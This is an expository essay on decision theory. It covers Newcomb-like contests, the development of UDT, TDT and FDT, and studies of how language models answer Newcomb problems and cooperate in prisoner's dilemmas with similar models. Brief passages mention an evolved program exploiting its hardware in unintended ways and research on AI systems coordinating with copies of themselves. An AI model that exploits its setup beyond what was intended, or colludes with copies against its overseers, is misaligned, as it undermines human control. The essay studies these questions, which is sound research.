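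Anyone who defends paying Omega must also say how much knowledge a person should set aside. With Omega's coin, the natural choice is to judge from before the toss. But Omega could instead base its offer on whether some distant digit of pi is odd, and there was never a time when that digit could have turned out either way. To justify paying once she knows the digit, a person has to judge her policy as if she had not yet calculated the digit, and the winning criterion doesn't specify what else she should disregard.

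## Contests in which everyone has the same opportunities

Joyce's Rachel says she is not rich because the psychologist left her no option better than $1,000. Ahmed calls this answer the "opportunity defence" and argues against it. If two-boxers are poorer only because predictors offer them less, followers of CDT should do at least as well as anyone else in a contest that offers everyone the same opportunities. Philosophers have devised several such contests, and each theory's followers do badly in some of them.

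### A check, an invoice and a light

Wells reads the riches argument as an inference to the best explanation, which starts from a fact and concludes that whatever would best explain it is probably true. Here the fact is that one-boxers are richer on average than two-boxers, and the proposed explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not. Wells avoids the version based on expected returns because it assumes EDT's formula.

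Wells rejects this explanation and offers his own, that one-boxers tend to have the neural property the predictor rewards. He still thinks winnings reveal something about rationality when the circumstances people cannot control favor nobody.

His example is a box whose contents depend on the toss of a fair coin. It holds a check for $6,000 if the coin lands heads and an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. A player may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and gets the same box either way. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who pay lose $2,000, and the obvious explanation for the difference is that paying is foolish.

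EDT and CDT agree about this game, so Wells adds a predictor and a light. After the coin has determined what is in the box, the predictor works out whether the player will pay for it and sets the light:

| | Predictor expects her to take it for free | Predictor expects her to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | Light on | On or off at random |
| Invoice in the box | On or off at random | Light off |

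The player may look at the light before she decides about the box. Looking is free, but she must pay $2,000 not to look.

It is hard to see why anyone would pay the fee, but a follower of EDT, whom Wells calls Eva, does. Suppose for simplicity that the predictor never errs. If Eva looks, she will reason in one of two ways:

- The light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor expected this, and then the light can be on only if the check is inside. She is sure to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance of the invoice, and her average gain is $2,667.
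- The light is off. If she takes the box for free, it certainly holds the invoice, and she loses $4,000. If she pays, there is a one-in-three chance of the check, and her average loss is $3,667.

Under EDT, Eva should therefore pay for the box whatever she sees. But before she looks, neither choice is evidence about how the coin landed, so she values paying at −$2,000 and taking the box for free at $1,000. She foresees that she will waste $3,000 if she looks, so she gives up $2,000 to avoid looking. She then takes the box for free, for an average net loss of $1,000.

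Casey follows CDT. Nothing she does can change what the box holds, so she never pays for it and has no reason to avoid the light. She gains $1,000 on average.

Both women get the same mixture of checks and invoices, so Eva can't blame her options. Wells points out that she envies Casey because of Casey's decisions, which Yudkowsky said a rational person never does. Wells also offers two-boxers a taunt of their own: "when it's fair, why ya poor?" The case is consistent with Lewis's proof, because no single choice in it earns a large pre-reward. It also gives CDT no advantage over FDT. An agent who follows FDT would also take the box without paying the fee, since that plan has the best average result.

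### Does Eva ever choose badly?

Wells considers the objection that Eva loses only because she cannot bind herself to look at the light and then take the box for free. He answers that Casey cannot bind herself either and still does better, so this inability doesn't explain the difference between them.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells has not presented any decision problem in which EDT does worse. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. According to Weatherson, Ahmed's complaint is that Eva and Casey are not in equivalent situations when they decide about the fee, because each knows which theory she will follow later. A follower of CDT who expected to become a follower of EDT before the second decision would pay the fee too.

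The average results after each signal give Eva a further defense:

| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who look and pay for the box | $3,000 (25% of the time) | −$3,667 (75%) | −$2,000 |
| People who look and take it for free | $2,667 (75% of the time) | −$4,000 (25%) | $1,000 |

People who pay do better than those who don't, whether the light is on or off, but they do worse overall because they see the light on less often. Eva can therefore say that among people with the same evidence, those who choose as she would are richer. Casey will answer that this comparison is unfair, because when the light is on, everyone who pays has a check but only two-thirds of the others do. The coin gives the players equal opportunities overall, but not among those who have seen the same thing.

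Frank Arntzenius's 2008 game, which was also designed to make EDT lose, had this difficulty. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each game, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win her bet. EDT always favors the Red Sox, because winners then win more and losers lose less, and its followers lose an average of 70 cents per game. But among bettors who hear the same prediction, those who bet on the Red Sox do better. Wells accepts this criticism of Arntzenius. Wells's own game avoids it because Eva pays the fee before she sees anything.

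Weatherson thinks Ahmed's complaint is unfair to Wells. One-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs about what is in the opaque box, because they expect to choose differently. If such differences invalidate a comparison of winnings, they invalidate the original riches argument too. This is a good answer to anyone using that argument for EDT, as Ahmed does, but it doesn't show that EDT is false.

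### A seller who predicts the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a game in which followers of CDT hand over money they could have kept. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer knows all this, and has no random device that she cannot predict.

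A follower of CDT asks what the seller has probably done already. Let p₁ be his probability that she expected him to buy box 1, and p₂ his probability that she expected him to buy box 2. These cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is no greater than one half. The corresponding box has at least an even chance of holding $3, and CDT values buying it at no less than

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

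So he buys a box. But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw it and left that box empty. His average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT recommends declining, which costs nothing.

The buyer can't use Rachel's defense. When the seller has predicted correctly, someone who buys box 1 could have made $2 by buying box 2 instead, and someone who declines could have made $2 with either box. The best available result is the same for both, but the buyer still ends up poorer. The seller profits from his losses, so she has a reason to seek out people like him.

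Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the game into a Dutch book, a series of deals that together guarantee a loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects, as any outside observer would, that he will lose 25 cents on it. Under CDT, he therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

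Like Eva with her $2,000, the buyer pays to avoid a choice he expects to make later. Anyone who excuses Eva because she has different evidence about her own future must excuse him too. But Oesterheld and Conitzer identify a difference that makes his case worse. A follower of CDT changes her mind about one-boxing after the predictor has examined her, when she can no longer affect the prediction. Nothing like this happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday. In Wells's game, Eva at least sees the light before she would change her mind, so she has a better excuse than he does.

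A seller who is right even slightly more than half the time can make a profit by putting a little over $2 in the boxes instead of $3. A causal decision theorist might reply that nobody could predict a careful follower of CDT, but most people can be predicted at least that well. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller who has read the code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

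Giving the buyer a coin does not fully solve the problem. CDT never ranks tossing a coin above buying whichever box looks better, so a buyer who follows CDT and breaks ties alphabetically would still lose money. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw him toss a coin.

Some causal decision theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best, by CDT's standard, to someone who is sure she will make it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but none of the three options in the seller's game is. Someone who is sure she will buy box 1 would rather have box 2, and someone who is sure she will decline thinks both boxes are probably full, so she would rather buy one.

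In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer let the buyer rely on the probabilities he had before he began to deliberate. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which an option must be best at the moment of choice. On this version, the buyer should remain undecided until something tips him toward one option. If the seller can't foresee which, the buyer gains 50 cents on average and does better than followers of EDT. If she can, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks declining is then intuitively better than buying, but he also understands the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything here.

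This reply removes the recommendation to lose money, but it leaves a predictable agent without clear advice. A computer program whose code others can read would often be predictable.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different repair, in which the buyer considers several sets of probabilities, including one where box 1 is probably empty and one where box 2 is probably empty. He judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. He then declines to buy a box, but he still takes both of Omega's boxes in Newcomb's problem.

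Schwarz finds another case, from Gallow, more puzzling. A player takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she will end up with, $100 in the next one, and a $100 debt in the one before it. If she is going to keep her box, swapping would bring her $100. If she is going to swap, her current box holds the debt and swapping gets rid of it. Either way, swapping is worth the $60 according to CDT, so its followers predictably lose $60, while followers of EDT keep their boxes and break even.

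Schwarz answers that the game subtly favors followers of EDT. If a follower of each theory takes box A first, the box is empty for one and contains a debt for the other. He grants that, strictly speaking, followers of CDT do not have worse options at the first stage. Equal opportunities at the start therefore do not satisfy him, and it is unclear what would.

### Death and the coin

Gibbard and Harper introduced the best-known problem of this kind in 1978. You are in Damascus, and Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay or go to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where you would be, and he cannot change his choice. If you are in the same city tomorrow, you die.

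In a 2014 paper, Ahmed added someone who sells the use of a fair coin, and Death cannot predict how it will land. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) sets the price at $1 and the value of survival at $1,000. Death predicts perfectly if you don't use the coin, so you are sure to die without it and have a 50% chance of surviving with it. Most people would buy the coin. EDT recommends this too, since by its formula buying the coin is worth $499 and the other options are worth nothing.

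CDT never recommends buying it. Let d be your probability that Death is in Damascus. The causal expected utilities are:

- Stay in Damascus: (1 − d) × 1,000
- Go to Aleppo: d × 1,000
- Pay for the coin: 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499

The first two always add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is 500 or more.

Joyce and others reply that this calculation stops too soon. Suppose you are 90% sure that you will stay in Damascus. Death is then probably there, so Aleppo looks better. But as you begin to lean toward Aleppo, it becomes more likely that Death is there instead. You go back and forth until you are evenly balanced, with both cities worth 500. Joyce thinks you may then choose either city, whereas Arntzenius thinks CDT tells you only what to believe. Both views imply that you should not buy the coin.

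In *Dicing with death*, a blog entry named after Ahmed's paper, Schwarz asks whether Death can also predict how someone in this balanced state will end up choosing. In dollars, the average results at first seem to be:

| What Death can predict | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | $500 | $499 |
| The coin only | $500 | $0 |
| How indecision ends, but not the coin | $0 | $499 |
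| Both | $0 | $0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows, but the third row is Ahmed's problem. Schwarz argues that CDT does not really recommend indecision there, since anyone who stays undecided is sure to die and every definite option looks better. Buying the coin is not stable either. If you are sure you will buy it, you think Death is equally likely to be in either city, and you could save $1 by going straight to Aleppo.

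Schwarz finds it awkward that CDT endorses no option here, but he also sees some appeal in this. He asks us to imagine that using the coin means losing both arms. If you are confident that you will use it anyway, going to Aleppo seems to offer an even chance of surviving with your arms. He also suggests ranking unstable choices by how good each looks to someone who has settled on it, which puts the coin first. This gives the right advice, but it scores each choice with the same number as EDT's formula, so a causal decision theorist who adopts the rule relies on EDT whenever her own theory finds no stable choice.

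Soares and Levinstein devised a variant that this rule does not cover. You can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where people who die get to talk with the gods, which you value at $1,501. Climbing is worth $500 if Death is waiting there and −$1 if he is not. Either city would be better for you than the mountain wherever Death is, so every standard version of CDT rejects climbing. Its followers die and get nothing, while followers of EDT and FDT die but get an outcome worth $500. Once again the losers' options were no worse than the winners', because everyone who faces Death could have survived by going to a different city.

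In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends CDT by asking how Death can predict everything except the coin. Lu argues that the story is incomplete without an explanation, and that once the explanation is given, it is no longer clear that you should buy the coin. If so, a causal decision theorist can reasonably accept CDT's advice not to buy it.

In his August 2026 analysis of Newcomb's problem, Neal also asks for more detail but reaches a different result. He argues that a predictor can be nearly perfect only if it simulates the chooser's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, a person facing the boxes can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one. Her choice may then cause the predictor to fill the box, so CDT recommends taking one box. If the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns and is only fairly accurate, CDT recommends taking both. Neal thinks CDT gives the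 right answer in each case.

If Neal is correct, followers of CDT get the million in the most extreme version of the problem, provided that a simulated chooser cares what the real one gets. His argument helps them much less against the seller with two boxes, because she needs to predict only slightly better than chance and can do that without simulating anyone.

### Which long run?

In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe, the two-boxer, tries to define a fair comparison. She and Erica agree to imagine the same choice repeated many times, because a player's average winnings would then almost certainly be close to their expected winnings. But how often the opaque box is full depends on who is playing.

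Erica compares her results in her rounds with Chloe's results in Chloe's rounds. Chloe first proposes comparing both choices within the same rounds, where two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. By this standard, a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the rounds the chooser can expect to face.

Erica answers with a game much like Death in Damascus. An 80% reliable predictor has put $100 behind one of two doors, black or white, choosing the one she expects the player not to open. Someone who always opens the black door earns $20 on average and would have earned $80 by opening the white one. The reverse is true for someone who always opens the white door, so both choices fail Chloe's standard.

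Chloe next proposes to judge strategies in the rounds that a perfectly undecided player would face, where the money is behind each door half the time. Every strategy then seems to earn $50. Erica objects that the predictor is still right 80% of the time, so the undecided player earns $20. To keep the $50, Chloe has to calculate as if nobody could predict her, which she knows is false.

A game with two envelopes shows the problem with this pretense. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is 90% reliable. Chloe's deliberation settles at a 7/8 probability of taking X. If she plays that way, she averages $11.25 per round, while Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. Chloe wants to say that she did as well as anyone could have in her rounds, but she admits this is false because she could also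 have taken Y every time.

She therefore stops trying to equalize opportunities. Her final proposal, the revision of CDT that Gallow has defended, measures how much each choice squanders. For two options A and B, the loss from choosing A is

(what B would have earned in A's rounds) − (what A earns in A's rounds)

and a choice is irrational if its loss is greater than the other's. One-boxing loses $1,000, while two-boxing has a loss of −$1,000, which is a gain. Opening either door loses $60, so both are permissible, which avoids the trouble with her first standard.

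In the envelope game, taking X earns $10 on average when Y would have earned $20, a loss of $10. Taking Y earns $20 when X would have earned $90, a loss of $70. The revised theory therefore requires Chloe to take X every time, and she averages $10, less than when she was undecided. She accepts this because she believes that rational people create wealth and need not end up with more of it. But she can no longer explain her poverty the way Rachel did, because envelope Y held $20 in every round, whatever the predictor expected her to do.

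## The research programme built on the criterion, 2009 to 2017

While philosophers mostly used such contests to defend or attack existing theories, Yudkowsky and the people around him at LessWrong and MIRI used the winning criterion to design a new one. They wanted a formal rule that would take a description of any fair problem and return the best choice. Gloria, who takes one box even if she first hears of Omega when it offers her the boxes, shows how a follower of such a rule would behave. But a programmer could not build her from that description, because it doesn't explain how she calculates what each choice would bring.

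Researchers changed the decision rule several times between 2009 and 2017, usually because someone had found a problem in which agents who followed the rule predictably ended up poorer than agents who chose differently.

### Problems without a theory

Gary Drescher came close to the idea in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. Yudkowsky and Soares list him among those who had explored similar theories, and they credit him with the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In that version, the predictor fills box B only if it expects the chooser to take B alone whether B looks full or empty, and it is wrong 1% of the time. As in the version from 2017, followers of both EDT and CDT usually find box B empty, so by the winning criterion a third theory was already needed.

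In July 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that he had an unpublished theory that gave the winning answer to Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and Parfit's stranded traveler. He then listed several problems for which he had no general theory, including counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for money after a coin has landed the wrong way. Yudkowsky thought that an agent expecting such offers would rewrite itself to pay, but he had no rule that recommended paying.

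Another problem came from the economist Robin Hanson. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer half the pie to the four outsiders and plan to keep a quarter each. The outsiders would get an eighth each instead of nothing, so the new majority wins, until someone breaks it up in the same way.

The winning criterion is much more useful for the coin problem than for the pie problem. People who pay Omega are richer on average, so a rule of refusing to pay fails the criterion. How much pie an agent gets by following a rule depends on what rules the other nine agents follow, and the criterion doesn't specify who those agents should be.

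### Two theories in one month

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, wrote that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon, and offered a theory of his own, which readers came to call updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai asks the reader to imagine being S, the decision algorithm of an AI. All the AI's memories and observations form an input, X, and S must return an output, Y. If S returns Y on input X, every program that runs S or a logically equivalent algorithm on that input also gets Y. The AI treats the universe as a program that contains S. It estimates how that program would run for each output S could return, and returns the output with the highest expected utility.

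Newcomb's problem then becomes a short program that depends on S both when Omega makes its prediction and when the agent takes the boxes. If Omega's prediction matches the output 99% of the time, "one box" earns $990,000 on average and "both boxes" earns $11,000.

EDT gives the same figures, but UDT treats observations differently. An EDT agent who sees how a coin has landed stops counting the other result, while a UDT agent keeps both results at their original weights. The UDT agent therefore pays the $100 in counterfactual mugging, because the $10,000 it would get if the coin landed the other way still outweighs that payment.

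Dai argues that such an AI can still act as if it learns, using the example of an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI gives a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores points for accuracy. After any series of draws, the best output is the share of red balls among those still in the urn, which is also the answer that ordinary updating gives.

Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky outlined his timeless decision theory (TDT) in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He begins with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Suppose you know exactly how each one is built but not the answer. In a standard causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the display on Mars should then give you no new information about the display on Venus. Yet once you learn that the Mars display shows 56,088, you know that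 the Venus display does too. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs an extra node for the result of the calculation, with arrows to both displays.

An agent's decision is also the result of a calculation, and a good predictor's forecast depends on the same result. A TDT agent sets the node for this result to each possible choice and recalculates everything the node's arrows lead to. A CDT agent changes only the node for its physical act, which has no arrow to the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, setting the result to "one box" makes box B 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "both boxes" makes B 99% likely to be empty. The expected values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. In the chewing-gum case, no arrow runs from the decision to the gene, so a TDT agent chews.

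TDT therefore gave Yudkowsky the combination of answers he wanted, but agents that follow it do worse in counterfactual mugging than agents that follow UDT. A TDT agent takes the result of the coin toss into account before comparing its options, and by then paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Yudkowsky acknowledged that UDT might have solved one of his open problems.

A reader replied with a game in which TDT seems to lose by its own standard. You submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma against one of Omega's programs, which all run TDT. If both players cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Omega's programs have the code you submitted, and each assigns equal probability to playing against your program and playing against another of Omega's.

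If you submit a CDT program, it always defects. Omega's programs get 2.5 on average if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so they cooperate and your program gets 6. If you submit a TDT program, all the programs cooperate and yours gets only 5. Even someone who follows TDT should therefore submit a CDT program.

Yudkowsky answered that the game could fall outside the class of problems his claims covered, because Omega's programs respond to how your program decides as well as to what it does. This is consistent with his definition of that class, but the exclusion is a serious limitation for a theory of machine decisions, since programs that can read each other's code might often respond this way.

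### A dilemma against an exact copy

Yudkowsky's long paper of 2010 set out TDT in full, and in 2013 Alex Altair compared the rival algorithms on Newcomb-like problems in a paper for MIRI. One standard test of these algorithms is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which a person plays against someone who reasons exactly as she does. The twins sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the payoffs to each player are:

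| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same. A player who follows CDT defects for the same reason that she would take both boxes.

Under TDT, a single node determines what both twins do. Setting it to "cooperate" gives the player $1,000,000, and setting it to "defect" gives her $1,000. UDT gives the same result because the program for this world runs S once for each twin, and both runs return the same output. FDT does too, because both twins act on the output of the same decision procedure. In each calculation the player cares only about her own money.

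Twins who both follow CDT leave with $1,000 each, and twins who both follow TDT leave with $1,000,000 each, so CDT fails by the winning criterion. A causal decision theorist can reply, as Rachel did, that her twin was going to defect anyway, so she could not have had the million.

Exact copies are rare, but Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that the other player need not be one. In their version, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you 90% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Then the average payoffs are:

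- Cooperating: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- Defecting: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

With these payoffs, cooperating does better whenever the choices match more than 75% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI could face such a dilemma with its own programmers, who know how it works and might predict its choice with 90% accuracy.

### Two blackmailers

Soares and Fallenstein, who worked at MIRI, explain why an organization concerned with AI safety would study such puzzles. They thought that a superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe if it made poor decisions at a critical moment, and that good test results would not rule this out. They give an example of unexpected behavior in a program that researchers used to evolve an oscillating circuit. The program turned the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

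They therefore wanted a theoretical account of what a good decision is before anyone tried to build a practical program. The ideal procedure might be impossible to run, but it would define what the program was supposed to approximate.

Soares and Fallenstein concluded that the designers need to understand the problem themselves rather than leave this work to the machine. A CDT machine would have a reason to improve its own decision rule, but it would turn itself into the son of CDT, which still loses whenever someone predicts its behaviour from its earlier code.

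They use two stories about an AI that has made a fortune on the stock market to show what an agent could lose by following the standard theories. In each, an honest researcher has the AI's source code and can predict its actions perfectly.

In Evidential Blackmail, the AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is one. She then sends a message asking for $100 million in either of two cases: there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The message explains this arrangement. An AI that follows EDT pays, because paying means that it loses only $100 million and refusing means that it loses $150 million. Before any message arrives, the average losses are:

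- An AI that would pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- An AI that would refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

The payment does nothing to prevent a scandal, so an AI that follows CDT refuses. (Yudkowsky and Soares later turned the scandal into termites.)

In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher has a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the AI at least $150 million each. If she releases it, the AI has a day to stop it by sending her $100 million. She releases it only if she is confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An AI that would refuse to pay loses nothing, because she would not release the virus. The 2017 blackmail case is a smaller version of this one, with a demand for $1,000.

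Soares and Fallenstein's remedy for Counterfactual Blackmail is policy selection. The AI first finds the best policy, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it has observed. The best policy here is to refuse, even when a virus is already in place.

Policy selection is not enough if the AI still evaluates plans causally. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher steals the AI's original code before the AI gets a chance to change itself. The AI can no longer affect what the stolen code contains, so a plan to refuse has no benefit under CDT. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the AI might even pay $49 million to avoid being patched to refuse. If it expects the researcher to release the virus anyway, the patch would cost it $50 million, the difference between refusing and paying.

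UDT avoids this loss because the AI and the stolen copy run the same algorithm. When the AI considers refusing, it supposes that the algorithm returns "refuse" wherever it runs, including in the researcher's prediction, in which case she would never release the virus.

### The output a program never gives

A deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input. If that output is "cooperate", supposing that it is "defect" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 does not equal 7,336. But an agent that follows TDT, UDT or FDT has to consider what would happen if its program returned each of the outputs it will not return. Soares and Fallenstein call these suppositions logical counterfactuals and found no satisfactory theory of them.

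In the examples so far, the person telling the story has decided which things change along with the program's output. An AI would have to work this out itself. It would have to recognize its own algorithm in another machine, even if it were written in a different programming language, and judge how its decision is connected to predictors who have only a rough model of it.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a form of UDT that replaces this judgment with mathematical proof. The agent starts with exact descriptions of itself and its world, and lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it searches for a proof that one of its options leads to it, and takes the first option for which it finds such a proof. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect Omega, it finds no proof that either option brings $1,001,000. It then finds a proof that taking one box brings $1,000,000, so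 it takes one box. In the twin dilemma it cooperates for the same reason.

No real computer could always establish that a proof doesn't exist, so this defines the best choice but is not a practical program. The definition also has a flaw, because in logic a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose a program always returns "Low", in a world where Low pays 1, Med pays 2 and High pays 3. Since the program provably never returns "Med", one can prove that if it returns "Med", the payoff is 3. The search may therefore pick Med as the program's best option, although High pays more.

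An agent that applies the search to itself avoids this problem. If it found a proof that it would never take some option, the search would lead it to take that option, making the proof false. But Soares and Fallenstein think the example still shows that proving "if" statements may be the wrong way to define what would have happened.

Their proof-based agent can also lose to a much weaker opponent. In a game they credit to Slepnev, a human and the agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT is a very powerful predictor, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, its best reply. The human gets $9 because he cannot predict the agent's choice and so cannot adjust his own to it. Yudkowsky had already said in 2009 that he did not know who should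 act first in such negotiations.

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares combined the earlier ideas in a formula that philosophers could compare directly with those of EDT and CDT. Let V be the payoff, x what the agent has observed, and E the expected value. The expression do(...) means setting one node of a graph and recalculating only what depends on it. The theories value an act a as follows:

- EDT: E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)
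- CDT: E(V | Obs = x, do(Act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

In the last line, P stands for the agent's beliefs and G for its graph, which shows logical as well as causal connections. The node FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's decision procedure when it observes x. Unlike the other agents, an FDT agent does not condition on x. It uses x only to select this node, so it leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees two full boxes. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing, and the formula gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. In the twin dilemma, it gives $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting.

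The formula works only if someone supplies the right graph. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding such graphs from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. They also consider an agent that avoids impossible suppositions by imagining that it had a different decision procedure. This doesn't help, because the predictor examined the agent's real procedure. For the prediction to match the imagined choice, the agent must suppose that its real procedure returned something else, which is the kind of impossible supposition it was trying to avoid.

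They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a mathematician doesn't know whether an open conjecture is true. Their FDT agent, Fiona, is almost certain that she will take one box, but she has to work out what would happen if her procedure told her to take both.

An observer can use the winning criterion to rank finished programs without logical counterfactuals, by running each one many times and counting the money. A program choosing its own output can't make this comparison, because it is only one of the programs. Yudkowsky proposed in 2009 that theorists define counterfactuals in whatever way makes agents win, because nobody can observe counterfactuals. That gives a way to test a proposed definition, but by 2017 nobody had found a definition that worked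 in general.

### Language models on Newcomb-like questions

Language models can answer these problems even though nobody has programmed a decision theory into them. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems to test language models. Some questions check whether a model can work out what EDT or CDT recommends, and others check which answer the model itself favors. More capable models tended to favor EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that the company tests models on decision theory to learn how future AI systems may choose to interact with copies of themselves.

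These tests measure stated opinion. The models do not win or lose anything, and a score for agreeing with EDT does not measure how well an agent would do. It is also hard to tell which theory a model's answers reflect. Emery Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT's answer. Cooper thinks that EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT cannot explain the disagreement on those questions. One of the 13 resembles the smoking case, and the model chose the equivalent of not smoking.

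Cooper left out 16 other responses because the questions involved more than decision theory. One question was whether an assistant must warn Alice after noticing that her program will produce an AI agent that acts more in line with CDT than with EDT. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. That is the "CDT" answer, but it may only express a view about what assistants owe their users.

Kundu and colleagues come closer to measuring winning, because they had some models play the prisoner's dilemma against each other and recorded the payoffs. In a first experiment, they told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and measured how often it cooperated. When they said nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full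 cooperation between 60% and 80%.

Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Under that assumption, with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile at scores above 50%. If the other player would otherwise do the opposite, the threshold is 75%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own gain and seldom to the total for both players. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

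This behavior often resembles EDT, but some of it is poor reasoning even by EDT's standard. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Such scores are no evidence of what the other player will do, so an agent that applied EDT competently would ignore them.

To measure payoffs, the researchers calculated similarity scores for five of the models from their real answers to other tests, then had the models play each other. Each player gets 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. The average payoff was 1.73 when the similarity scores came from questions about moral reasoning, and 1.02 when they came from a very hard exam on which the models' answers differed widely.

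These averages show that a group of models earns more when its members cooperate, which causal decision theorists have never denied, but not that an individual model earns more by cooperating. GPT 5.4 mini always defected when told only a similarity score, and a model that does this earns more than any partner that cooperates with it. It would lose this advantage against partners that could predict its choice and defect in return.
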